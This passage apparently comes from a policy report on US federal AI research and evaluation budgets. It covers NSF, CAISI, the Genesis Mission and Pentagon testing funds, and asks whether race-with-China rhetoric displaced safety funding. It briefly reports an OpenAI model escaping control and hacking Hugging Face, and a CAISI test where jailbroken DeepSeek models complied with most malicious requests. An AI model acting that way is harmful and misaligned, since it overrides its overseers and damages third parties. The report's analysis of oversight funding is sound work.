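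The official language changed sharply between those requests. The White House's *Research and Development* (2024), a chapter of Biden's FY2025 budget, refers to realizing AI's benefits "while managing its risks". NITRD's account of Trump's FY2026 request says federal research should help "achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". Even under Biden, though, safety did not have its own budget line. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, lists $65 million at the Commerce Department for both "leadership and responsible innovation" and $455 million at the Energy Department for a mixture of AI, cybersecurity and energy-sector resilience.

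In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe AI systems, with part of the money coming from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker. The grants ran for several years, but their total was about 2% of NSF's core AI research funding for a single year. NSF supported other safety work, but this program was unusual in having safety as its stated purpose.

NSF also leads a network of university AI institutes, as Congress directed in the 2020 Act, according to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. Most of the institutes apply AI to fields such as farming, education or chemistry. One studies trustworthy AI in law and society, with support from NIST. Total federal funding for the network was $118.5 million in FY2023 and $69 million in FY2024, and Biden requested $72.3 million for FY2025. NIST's contribution fell from $4.7 million to $1.3 million,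 and the FY2025 request included nothing from NIST. Since institutes receive multiyear awards, a one-year drop may reflect the timing of grants. These declines also came before the Trump administration changed the government's language.

### The proposed cut to the National Science Foundation

The FY2027 request for NSF is the clearest case of race rhetoric coexisting with cuts to capability research. The President requested $3.96 billion, which is 55% below the FY2026 appropriation and 79% below the ceiling in the CHIPS and Science Act. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the request, lists AI among NSF's priorities, at $655.2 million, but even that is less than NSF had planned to spend on AI in FY2025. Funding for biotechnology, quantum science and advanced manufacturing would also fall.

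AI would lose much less than the rest of NSF and would make up 16.5% of the agency's requested budget. The same share of NSF's FY2025 budget would have been about $1.5 billion, nearly three times NITRD's estimate for NSF's core AI research that year. The administration therefore seems to have favored AI within a budget it wanted to shrink, which would fit a government that cares about the AI race but cares more about reducing NSF.

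A general cut of this size can hurt safety research even if no one chooses to cut it. Under the request, NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. University proposals on the reliability of AI would face the same drop if they succeeded at the average rate. NSF could soften this by favoring AI proposals, and safety proposals among them, but the published AI line does not show whether it would.

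The administration defended NSF's smaller role mainly on grounds other than competition with China, such as research quality. Kovac reported that when lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, he replied that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Critics, however, linked the proposed NSF cut to competition. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, welcomed new AI grants from the Energy Department but worried that they came alongside the cut. The article also cites Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that the decisive advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy and research. On that view, a government could take rivalry with China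 very seriously and still see the NSF cut as a mistake.

So far, Congress has followed the previous year's budget more closely than the President's request. The administration requested about $3.9 billion for NSF in both FY2026 and FY2027. Congress provided $8.75 billion for FY2026, and for FY2027 Senate appropriators proposed 1% more than that and House appropriators 20% less. The simple rule in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, that Congress grants a steady fraction of the request, fails badly here, since 95% of the FY2026 request would have been about $3.7 billion. The broader idea that budgets change little from year to year fits much better, at least in the Senate.

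Research agencies other than NSF also faced cuts. The President's FY2026 request would have reduced funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's work in physics and scientific computing, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion, according to the office's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. For FY2027, the President requested a 15% cut and House appropriators proposed a 1% increase, as AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the FY2026 request for all federal research and development at $181.4 billion, 6% less than the year before. Because the proposed cuts were so broad, it is hard to attribute the losses at any one agency to competitive framing.

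### What the AI Action Plan recommended

In July 2025, between those two budget requests, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan also argues for safety research on grounds that someone worried about losing control of AI could mostly accept. It points out that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake.

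The plan recommends a program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with help from CAISI and NSF. Interpretability research studies how a model reaches its outputs, and robustness research tries to make models work reliably under attack or when conditions change. The plan also recommends that NIST, the Energy Department and NSF develop the science of measuring AI systems, and that the government test the most advanced models for national security risks.

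These recommendations count against the idea that race rhetoric simply drives safety off the agenda. The plan treats understanding and controlling AI as a way to use more of it, which is close to arguing that testing helps a country win the race. But the plan is a strategy and attaches no money to the recommendations, so how much funding they received depended on the next budget.

The FY2027 budget request treated the agencies very differently. The administration asked for $73 million for AI work at NIST, up from $56 million, with nearly all of the increase for CAISI. NIST's quantum work would lose $28 million and its biotechnology work $19 million. NSF, which the plan had named as a partner in both interpretability and evaluation, would lose more than half its budget. These changes could move publicly funded AI safety work away from open-ended university research and toward government testing,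 even if total funding for it changed little. They could also leave testers with fewer methods, since someone has to work out how to measure a dangerous ability before an agency can test for it.

NITRD's May 2026 account says that the FY2026 request for AI research "supports the priorities outlined in America's AI Action Plan". But the President sent that request to Congress on May 2, 2025, more than two months before the White House released the plan, so the published plan cannot have determined the amounts. Officials may already have been working toward the same priorities. Still, this timing is what one would expect if officials often add the language of a race to decisions they have already made.

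### New money and the Genesis Mission

Congress did provide some new AI money in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget reconciliation law passed in July 2025 that itself supplied the funds. The Energy Department received $150 million to clean and organize its scientific data for use in AI. The law also directed the department to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering that draw on the data. The nuclear security agency received $115 million to speed up its work with AI. Neither provision set money aside for evaluating the resulting systems or for research on controlling them.

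The $265 million is far less than the $5 billion the White House announced for the Genesis Mission a year later, but it is easier to identify as an addition to federal AI spending. President Trump had launched Genesis by executive order in November 2025 to build a shared platform of supercomputers, data and AI tools and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order called for "global technology dominance" (quoted in Skinner 2026). Liu reported that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, asked in April 2026 about the pace being set by "our strategic competitors and adversaries outside, namely China".

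Genesis began without a defined budget. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the Energy Department announced $320 million in December 2025, largely for national laboratories. In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million for teams applying AI to scientific problems. These two announcements account for almost all of the $614 million it had offered by mid-2026, most of it from its regular budget.

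In July the department chose 278 projects. Skinner describes them as sharing up to $5 billion, but this seems to confuse the awards with the government-wide total. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) says that the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI and nuclear energy, was about one-fifth of the funding for all 278. The projects therefore share roughly $300 million, close to what the department had offered in March.

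The White House did not break down the $5 billion by agency in its announcement. AIP and Skinner together give amounts for four agencies.

| Agency | Amount announced | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Over $1.3 billion | FY2027 |
| Pentagon | Over $200 million | FY2026 |
| NSF | $583 million | $400 million over four years for automated laboratories; the rest for data |
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | Research awards |
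| NASA | Over $100 million | The next few years |

These sums come to about $2.4 billion, roughly half the announced total. More than 60% of the $2.4 billion is military, and the largest item depends on a budget that Congress had not passed. NSF's $400 million averages $100 million a year. Describing the $5 billion as new civilian research money for 2026 would therefore misstate the year, the purpose and probably the source.

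Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Kovac. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Both statements could be true if agencies are relabeling AI projects they would have funded anyway. The FY2027 request went further in at least one field, proposing to cut the Energy Department's work on modeling the Earth and environment by 76% and turn the rest toward "harnessing AI" and joining Genesis, according to AIP. This would clearly redirect research toward AI, but the research displaced would be on the climate and environment, not AI safety.

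None of the 18 challenges in the White House's July announcement concerns the safety of AI systems. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, running the electricity grid, designing weapons components and building laboratories that conduct experiments automatically. Three are listed under protecting the nation from emerging threats, but these use AI as a tool, for example to detect unusual biological signatures. Some projects will probably need reliability research to succeed, since engineers are unlikely to trust an AI model of a nuclear plant without checking its errors. That research may be useful beyond the project, but the announcement includes no separate funding for it. Under the definitions used here, Genesis is capability spending, and all $5 billion belongs in the denominator of the safety share.

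Companies and other partners had also pledged more than $800 million by July (Department of Energy, 2026) and $2.5 billion by November, none of it public money. Much of this support is computing time and access to models. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits.

Congress has been cautious about funding the Genesis Mission. By late November both chambers had rejected the President's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding", and said that he had been making his case to Congress for many months. His program has the President's support, a named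 rival and a comparison to the Manhattan Project. Even with these advantages, it did not win the full request for capability research, so the lack of a large safety budget is weak evidence that race rhetoric took money away from safety.

The President created another body in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The FY2027 request came six months before the announcement, so it could not have included a line for the task force by name. Agencies have been running on a stopgap law since the fiscal year began, and such laws generally continue existing programs without starting new ones. Any money the task force has spent so far has therefore probably come from the participating agencies' existing budgets.

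## The budget of the American AI testing center

CAISI's main job is to test advanced AI models, so its budget is the most direct American evidence on how race rhetoric affects evaluation funding. In 2025 the government changed the office's name and mission but not its funding. In 2026 the President asked Congress to nearly triple that funding, and his administration justified the request in terms of economic rivalry.

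### From safety to standards

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI risks. In a strategic vision published in May 2024, the institute argued that safety would build trust, trust would lead people to adopt AI, and adoption would drive innovation. Its remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

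According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The 2025 amount came from a full-year stopgap law, so Congress made no new decision about it.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new mission kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It no longer mentioned individual rights. It also gave the center several tasks concerning rivals, including comparing American systems with those of adversaries,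 looking for back doors in foreign models, assessing the state of international competition, and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, observed that the center "survived the transition" between administrations while its name and mission statement changed. Much of the technical work could continue too, because the safety institute had already tested models for dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology. The choice of models shifted, at least in published work. In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart reported on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious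 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Anyone choosing between these models could use that result. But a comparison like this shows only which country's models resist misuse better, not whether those models are safe enough.

### The FY2026 money

For FY2026, Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including at most $10 million on CAISI. At least $45 million therefore had to go to AI work outside CAISI, so the instructions protected NIST's other AI projects better than they protected the center. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had lobbied for the money, mistakenly described the $55 million as a maximum when it welcomed the bill.

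NIST also takes time to commit the AI money it receives. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST had $51 million for AI in FY2025 but obligated (legally committed to spend) only $38.2 million, or 75%. It obligated about 97% of its quantum money and 98% of its biotechnology money that year. NIST expected to catch up in FY2026 by obligating $70 million for AI, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

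NIST's AI work was running well below its approved budget in the year the government renamed the center, although appropriations had not changed. The shortfall could come from the federal hiring freeze of January 2025, slow contracting, or the center's reorganization that summer. The submission gives no separate figure for CAISI's obligations.

### The FY2027 request

The President requested $27 million for CAISI for FY2027. The table compares that request with those for other parts of NIST. It uses the $10 million maximum for CAISI's FY2026 funding.

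| Part of NIST | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | FY2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10.0 | 27.0 | +170% |
| Other AI work | 46.0 | 46.0 | 0% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% |
| Biotechnology | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% |
| All laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | −14% |
| NIST total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | −54% |

NIST's documents give slightly different budgets for CAISI. The submission adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million, but the slides that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 show the center growing from $11 million to $28 million. The slides appear to count an inflation adjustment twice. NIST added $0.947 million to the original $10 million in its AI line to cover rising costs, then added the $16.053 million increase, which brings the total to exactly $27 million.

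The 53.8% cut to NIST would affect the agency's scientists less than its size suggests. About two-thirds of the $993.2 million reduction, or $663.2 million, is money for projects that members of Congress had added for a single year. Another $175 million comes from closing a program that advises small manufacturers. Excluding the members' projects, NIST would lose 28% of its budget, which is still a severe cut. It would leave CAISI with 3.7% of NIST's laboratory money, up from 1.2%.

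NIST justified the CAISI increase, the only increase in its request, as a way to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Taken alone, this strongly supports the idea that competitive framing can win money for testing. The administration had proposed deep cuts across civilian science, yet it chose to expand a testing office and explained the choice almost entirely in competitive terms.

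A comparison with the previous year weakens that reading. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) also promised to "enable U.S. dominance in AI technologies", but it requested no increases and proposed cutting laboratory programs by 17% and eliminating 556 positions in them. The administration used much the same language in both years but asked for more testing money only in the second, so something else must explain the difference. By April 2026 the White House had its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI specific jobs, and models had become much more capable.

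In its FY2027 request, NIST said the United States is in a "battle for global leadership" in AI, quantum science and biotechnology. It requested 30% more for AI but about a third less for each of the other two, citing the need to be cost-effective for both cuts. Quantum science may be doing better elsewhere, since Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) lists quantum research among the areas the government-wide budget would boost. Even so, a reader could not have predicted from the shared rhetoric which of NIST's three fields would gain.

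### What the new money would buy

About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to find their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. This is separate from the center's existing base funding, which is also about $11 million. The other $5 million of the increase would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

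That last phrase repeats a heading in the AI Action Plan, under which the White House recommended that CAISI evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. Such tests could be useful, because users would benefit from knowing if a government is making a model withhold facts from them. But the tests cover political speech, which has little to do with whether a model is controllable or could help someone cause serious harm. An evaluator told to promote American values may also find it awkward to report that an American model falls short of them.

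NIST's list of 34 new positions looks more like the staff of a conventional testing laboratory. It includes five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists, two senior specialists in offensive hacking, two physical scientists and one AI standards architect. None of the job titles concerns speech or values, although an evaluation scientist could work on either. Salaries and benefits would account for $5.1 million, just under a third of the increase. The largest other items are $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment.

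CAISI's budget seems to be growing, with part of the growth redirected to other purposes. Without the $5 million for speech and values, CAISI would still have $22 million, more than twice its FY2026 maximum. The request does not divide the rest between American and Chinese models. But even if the center had spent all of its $10 million on testing American models for dangerous capabilities, that work would shrink under a $27 million budget only if more than $17 million, or 63% of the total, went to other purposes.

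NIST judges success by the number of reports CAISI publishes, which makes the redirection harder to track. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four or five a year. The target doesn't specify which country's models the reports should cover, how deep the tests should go, or whether a developer should fix the problems CAISI finds. Khlaaf and Myers West's warning applies here, because CAISI could publish twice as many evaluations without anyone setting a threshold that a model could fail.

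### The authorization bill

While the President's request was before the appropriators, the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give CAISI a basis in law. Its stated purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership in research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems, which makes evaluation one of the areas in which the country should lead. The bill would also rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym. The key word in the office's name would then have changed from "safety" to "standards" to "security" in under three years.

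According to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the center would evaluate "AI-related national and economic security risks" and work with industry on a voluntary basis. The bill therefore would not create the kind of demand for tests that a legal requirement for companies to test would.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, twice what CAISI had but $7 million less than the President had requested two months earlier. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He argued that $20 million was too little for the center's many responsibilities, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said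 she would have supported the $100 million. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but worried that it could endanger the bill. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

People who all wanted the center to grow gave widely different figures for its budget. The bill's sponsor thought the center needed five times what his own bill provided. The obstacles to a larger budget were uncertainty about costs and caution about getting the bill through the House. Disagreement about rivalry with China does not explain the gap, since nobody on the committee appears to have objected to the bill's stated purpose and the vote was unanimous. This fits the view that ordinary budget politics matter more than rhetoric.

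### An incident as a budget argument

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had slipped out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified to the House Science Committee about the FY2027 budget. In its briefing for members, the committee had proposed asking how the budget would affect "global dominance of emerging technologies". Obernolte instead spoke about "the loss of control at OpenAI", which he said "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". He repeated that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

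This was an argument about safety in the strict sense, because the danger Obernolte described came from an American company's own model, and a bigger lead over China would not have prevented it. However, he had already proposed the same amount in June, before the incident gave him a vivid reason for it. Kingdon similarly described advocates who wait for a problem to which they can attach a solution.

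Kratsios agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", but FedScoop does not report him endorsing a specific amount. He emphasized recruitment, because people who can test advanced models earn far more in industry, and he hoped to bring them into government for temporary tours of duty. The request budgets $169,279 a year for each of the most senior specialists, which illustrates the difficulty of competing with industry. More money could help, but only if CAISI is allowed to spend it on competitive pay or outside contractors.

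The hearing shows that race rhetoric has not replaced discussion of losing control of AI, even in a committee that had framed its questions around dominance. It is weaker evidence about funding, because Obernolte sits on the committee that authorizes the center, while the appropriations committees decide how much money it gets.

### The appropriations bills

The House Appropriations Committee had approved its FY2027 bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In its summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the committee's majority promises investment in "efforts to counter Communist China". The bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives NIST $1 billion for research and services, of which about $274.6 million is for projects in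 members' districts. That leaves about $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the President requested. To give CAISI the full $27 million, the House would have to cut some other laboratory program by more than the President had proposed.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on November 12. According to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill would give NIST $1.1 billion so that the country "remains at the forefront" of AI and other fields. The summary does describe a race against China, but to the Moon. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents research in AI, quantum science, and weather and climate as ways to "enhance American competitiveness". Because that phrase covers climate research as well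 as AI, it is not much help in predicting what a committee will fund.

Neither the House bill's paragraphs on NIST nor the Senate summary specifies an amount for CAISI. For FY2026, Congress put the center's $10 million in an explanatory statement rather than in the law itself, and committees usually handle sums this small that way. The headline totals therefore do not show whether either chamber accepted the President's request for $27 million.

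Both chambers did propose a large increase for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips and other technology. The bureau received $235 million for FY2026. The House bill would give it $450 million and the Senate bill $414.2 million. Even the smaller increase, about $179 million, is more than six times CAISI's entire requested budget. Competitive and security arguments apply directly to the bureau because its job is to keep technology from foreign adversaries, while CAISI's supporters first have to persuade lawmakers that testing models is part of the same competition.

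The center has to wait for new funding because the current stopgap law holds agencies at existing levels until December 11. The House cleared that law on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). At the end of November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration has reportedly suggested an extension to March 31.

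A stopgap can include exceptions that give particular programs more money. Trapnell mentions White House requests for exceptions for defense, missile defense and fighting wildfires, among other priorities, but does not mention CAISI. If the center stays at its old rate until the end of March, it will have about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, compared with about $13.5 million under the President's request. The center would then have six months to fill positions that NIST had planned to fill over a year.

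### Safety groups and the language of competition

Twenty-six organizations outside Congress wrote to House appropriators in April 2026, asking them to protect "the United States' edge" in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) is the first signatory listed. The others include groups concerned with severe risks from AI, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, as well as universities, a software industry association and companies such as Workday. They asked Congress to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the FY2026 level but did not name a figure.

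The letter presents a larger budget as a way to support "American innovation and competitiveness" and carry out the AI Action Plan. The signatories also made a more traditional case for testing, writing that measuring AI's capabilities, limitations and risks would build public trust and protect people from harm. The safety institute had made a similar argument in 2024. But the word "safety" appears only in the name of one signatory, and the letter does not discuss loss of control or name China.

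One explanation is that the signatories tactically chose reasons their audience already accepted. They were writing to a Republican-led committee about the budget of an office whose previous name the administration had rejected. A coalition that includes both AI safety groups and a software industry association also needs wording that all its members can sign. If this explanation is right, the letter shows how advocates believe appropriators think but gives little evidence of what the advocates themselves want.

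ARI, at least, seems to take the rivalry with China seriously as well as using it to win support. The group has also lobbied for more money for export controls, and it blames underfunding of the Bureau of Industry and Security for some of the smuggling of American chips into China.

The letter's effect is hard to judge. The President had already requested $27 million when the groups wrote, so their letter did not cause that increase. After ARI organized a similar letter the year before, Congress raised NIST's total budget but left CAISI at $10 million. Asking for evaluation money in order to maintain an American edge also carries a risk, because it gives appropriators no reason to object if CAISI spends the money on measuring that edge.

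### Evidence of displacement at CAISI

There is little sign that safety's share of federal AI money fell because of the new rhetoric. By NITRD's totals, CAISI's $10 million was about 0.26% of federal AI research funding in FY2024 and 0.24% in FY2025. The share fell slightly because a stopgap law kept CAISI's funding at the old amount while the estimated total grew. If Congress approves $27 million for CAISI, its share would fall below the FY2025 level only if the total exceeded about $11 billion. The larger military programs could change this conclusion, depending on how much of their spending counts as AI research.

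The case for a direct loss of funding is only slightly stronger. The center's budget stayed flat for three years, while NIST's other AI work grew from about $41 million in FY2025 to $46 million in FY2026. However, Congress set the $10 million level while the office still had "safety" in its name. The new language may have protected the office. The same administration tried twice to abolish NIST's manufacturing advice program, and there was a realistic possibility that it would have tried to do the same to an AI Safety Institute, though nobody can know what would have happened under the old name.

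There is much more evidence that competitive framing redirected the center's work. The government rewrote CAISI's mission around national security and foreign competition in 2025, before it proposed any budget increase, so the center took on tasks such as studying Chinese models within the same $10 million. Those tasks must have taken staff time from other work, unless NIST gave the center more money without disclosing it. The FY2027 request would relieve that pressure while tying $5 million to speech and values. CAISI's 2027 reports will be better evidence of its priorities than the size of its budget. The center could meet its target of eight reports by studying only Chinese models, without publishing anything about the American models that most Americans use.

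## American military AI spending and the money for testing

CAISI's supporters have to persuade Congress that testing AI helps the country compete. Military officials don't have to make that argument, because the purpose of the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) is to prepare to fight other states. The military budget therefore shows how much testing officials pay for, and which kinds they prefer, when they take rivalry for granted. Competitive framing hardly varies across that budget, so the budget can't show what effect adding it would have.

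### Contracts and their potential value

Almost all the potential value of federal AI contracts is military. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected three batches of contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions for their Brookings Institution report, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*

| Batch | Defense AI contracts | Potential value of defense contracts | Defense share of federal potential value | Money obligated, all agencies |
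|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 254 | $269 million | 76% | $261 million |
| 2024 | 657 | $4.3 billion | 95% | $675 million |
| 2026 | 1,319 | $90.7 billion | 98.9% | $7.2 billion |

Potential value is what the government would pay if it used every option and placed every order that a contract allows. If the Army signs a five-year contract for up to $100 million of targeting software and places a first order for $5 million, the potential value is $100 million, but the Army has obligated only $5 million and may never order more. Contracts that price each order separately account for most of the potential value in the 2026 batch. Across all agencies, obligations in that batch came to 8% of potential value, down from 74% in the 2022 batch. The Pentagon's obligations therefore cannot exceed $7.2 billion, less than a twelfth of the $90.7 billion.

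The contract counts are also hard to compare. The first batch covers more than five years, the second about 20 months and the third about 30 months. The 657 defense contracts in the middle row exceed the 489 that Denford and colleagues give for the whole government in that batch, so the figure probably includes contracts from the first batch. Military AI contracting has clearly grown, but these figures don't reliably show how fast.

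### Requests for AI and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own category in its FY2026 budget request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. It requested $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. The total is a loose measure of AI spending because the category includes remotely piloted aircraft. The money was also scattered across the budget, so Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, had to search the supporting documents for words such as "autonomous" to find it.

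For FY2027 the Pentagon asked for far more, most of it outside the regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion in one-time funding for AI and autonomy, which Congress would provide through a reconciliation law.

| Item | One-time request for FY2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Drones and defenses against drones | 53.6 |
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 |
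| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| AI "pace setting projects" | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

The department justified the computing as a source of "enduring strategic advantage" and the smaller projects as a way to "stay ahead of our adversaries". It listed infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent as the foundations it needs for AI, but not testing. Among the drone items, it mentions testing only under "collaborative autonomy", a $4.5 billion item for software that lets unmanned systems work together. The same document promises "rigorous, realistic testing" of the Golden Dome missile defense system, so style alone does not explain the omission.

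The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that works with American commandos. Its funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, including $1 billion from the regular budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is a 240-fold increase. However, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all unmanned efforts, so some of the increase would replace money that other offices used to receive.

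Congress is unlikely to provide anything close to this. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted another one-time defense bill would pass. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that by late November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the regular budget. DAWG would receive an additional $3 billion, less than 6% of the one-time request.

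In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee's majority warns of "increasingly aligned adversaries", starting with China, but it objects to one-time funding, which it thinks gives manufacturers no reason to expand. It also complains that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. The same law gave the nuclear security agency $115 million for AI.

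A program in the regular budget has fared much better. The Pentagon requested $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside piloted fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service, three congressional committees proposed between $2.44 billion and $2.58 billion. Both requests were justified by the same rivalry, so the way the money was requested seems to explain the difference better than the rhetoric does.

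### The independent test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether major weapons work before the military commits to them. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E reviews their plans, monitors the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. It covers ships, missiles and aircraft as well as AI, and has no public budget line for AI.

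On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He described the change as support for an "America First" defense strategy (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He wrote that redundant functions in the office were making it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

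The next table, from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), compares the office's account with the military's whole budget for research, development and testing.

| Fiscal year | Operational test account ($ million) | All research, development and testing ($ billion) | Account's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 348.7 | 143.3 | 0.24% |
| 2026, enacted | 336.1 | 210.4 | 0.16% |
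| 2027, requested | 112.4 | 343.7 | 0.03% |

The share falls partly because one-time money raises the total for FY2026 and FY2027. Without that money, the FY2027 share would be 0.05%. But the account's funding would also fall by two-thirds in a single year, under what would be the largest military budget in American history.

Congress did not accept the cut at first. The FY2026 defense appropriation, which it passed months after Hegseth's order, gave the account only 4% less than the year before. A separate defense policy law required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The administration then requested $112.4 million. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren and other lawmakers on the armed services committees argued that the department was failing to meet the new requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

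The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the effects of the reorganization. Before the order, the testing office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number dropped to 30 and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the cyber assessment program, which checks resistance to hacking, went from 10 positions to 5 and then recovered to 9, while the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

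DOT&E also oversees fewer weapons programs, 173 in 2025 compared with 265 in 2024, although GAO attributes the drop to several factors. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor had managed.

The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast-track route for weapons that the services want to prototype or field within about five years, which makes it attractive for fast-changing technology such as drones. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programs on this route were on DOT&E's list. DOT&E staff, whose office had just lost most of its people, worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, which measure how weapons and their targets withstand real hits. Their warning does not show how many weapons have skipped a test.

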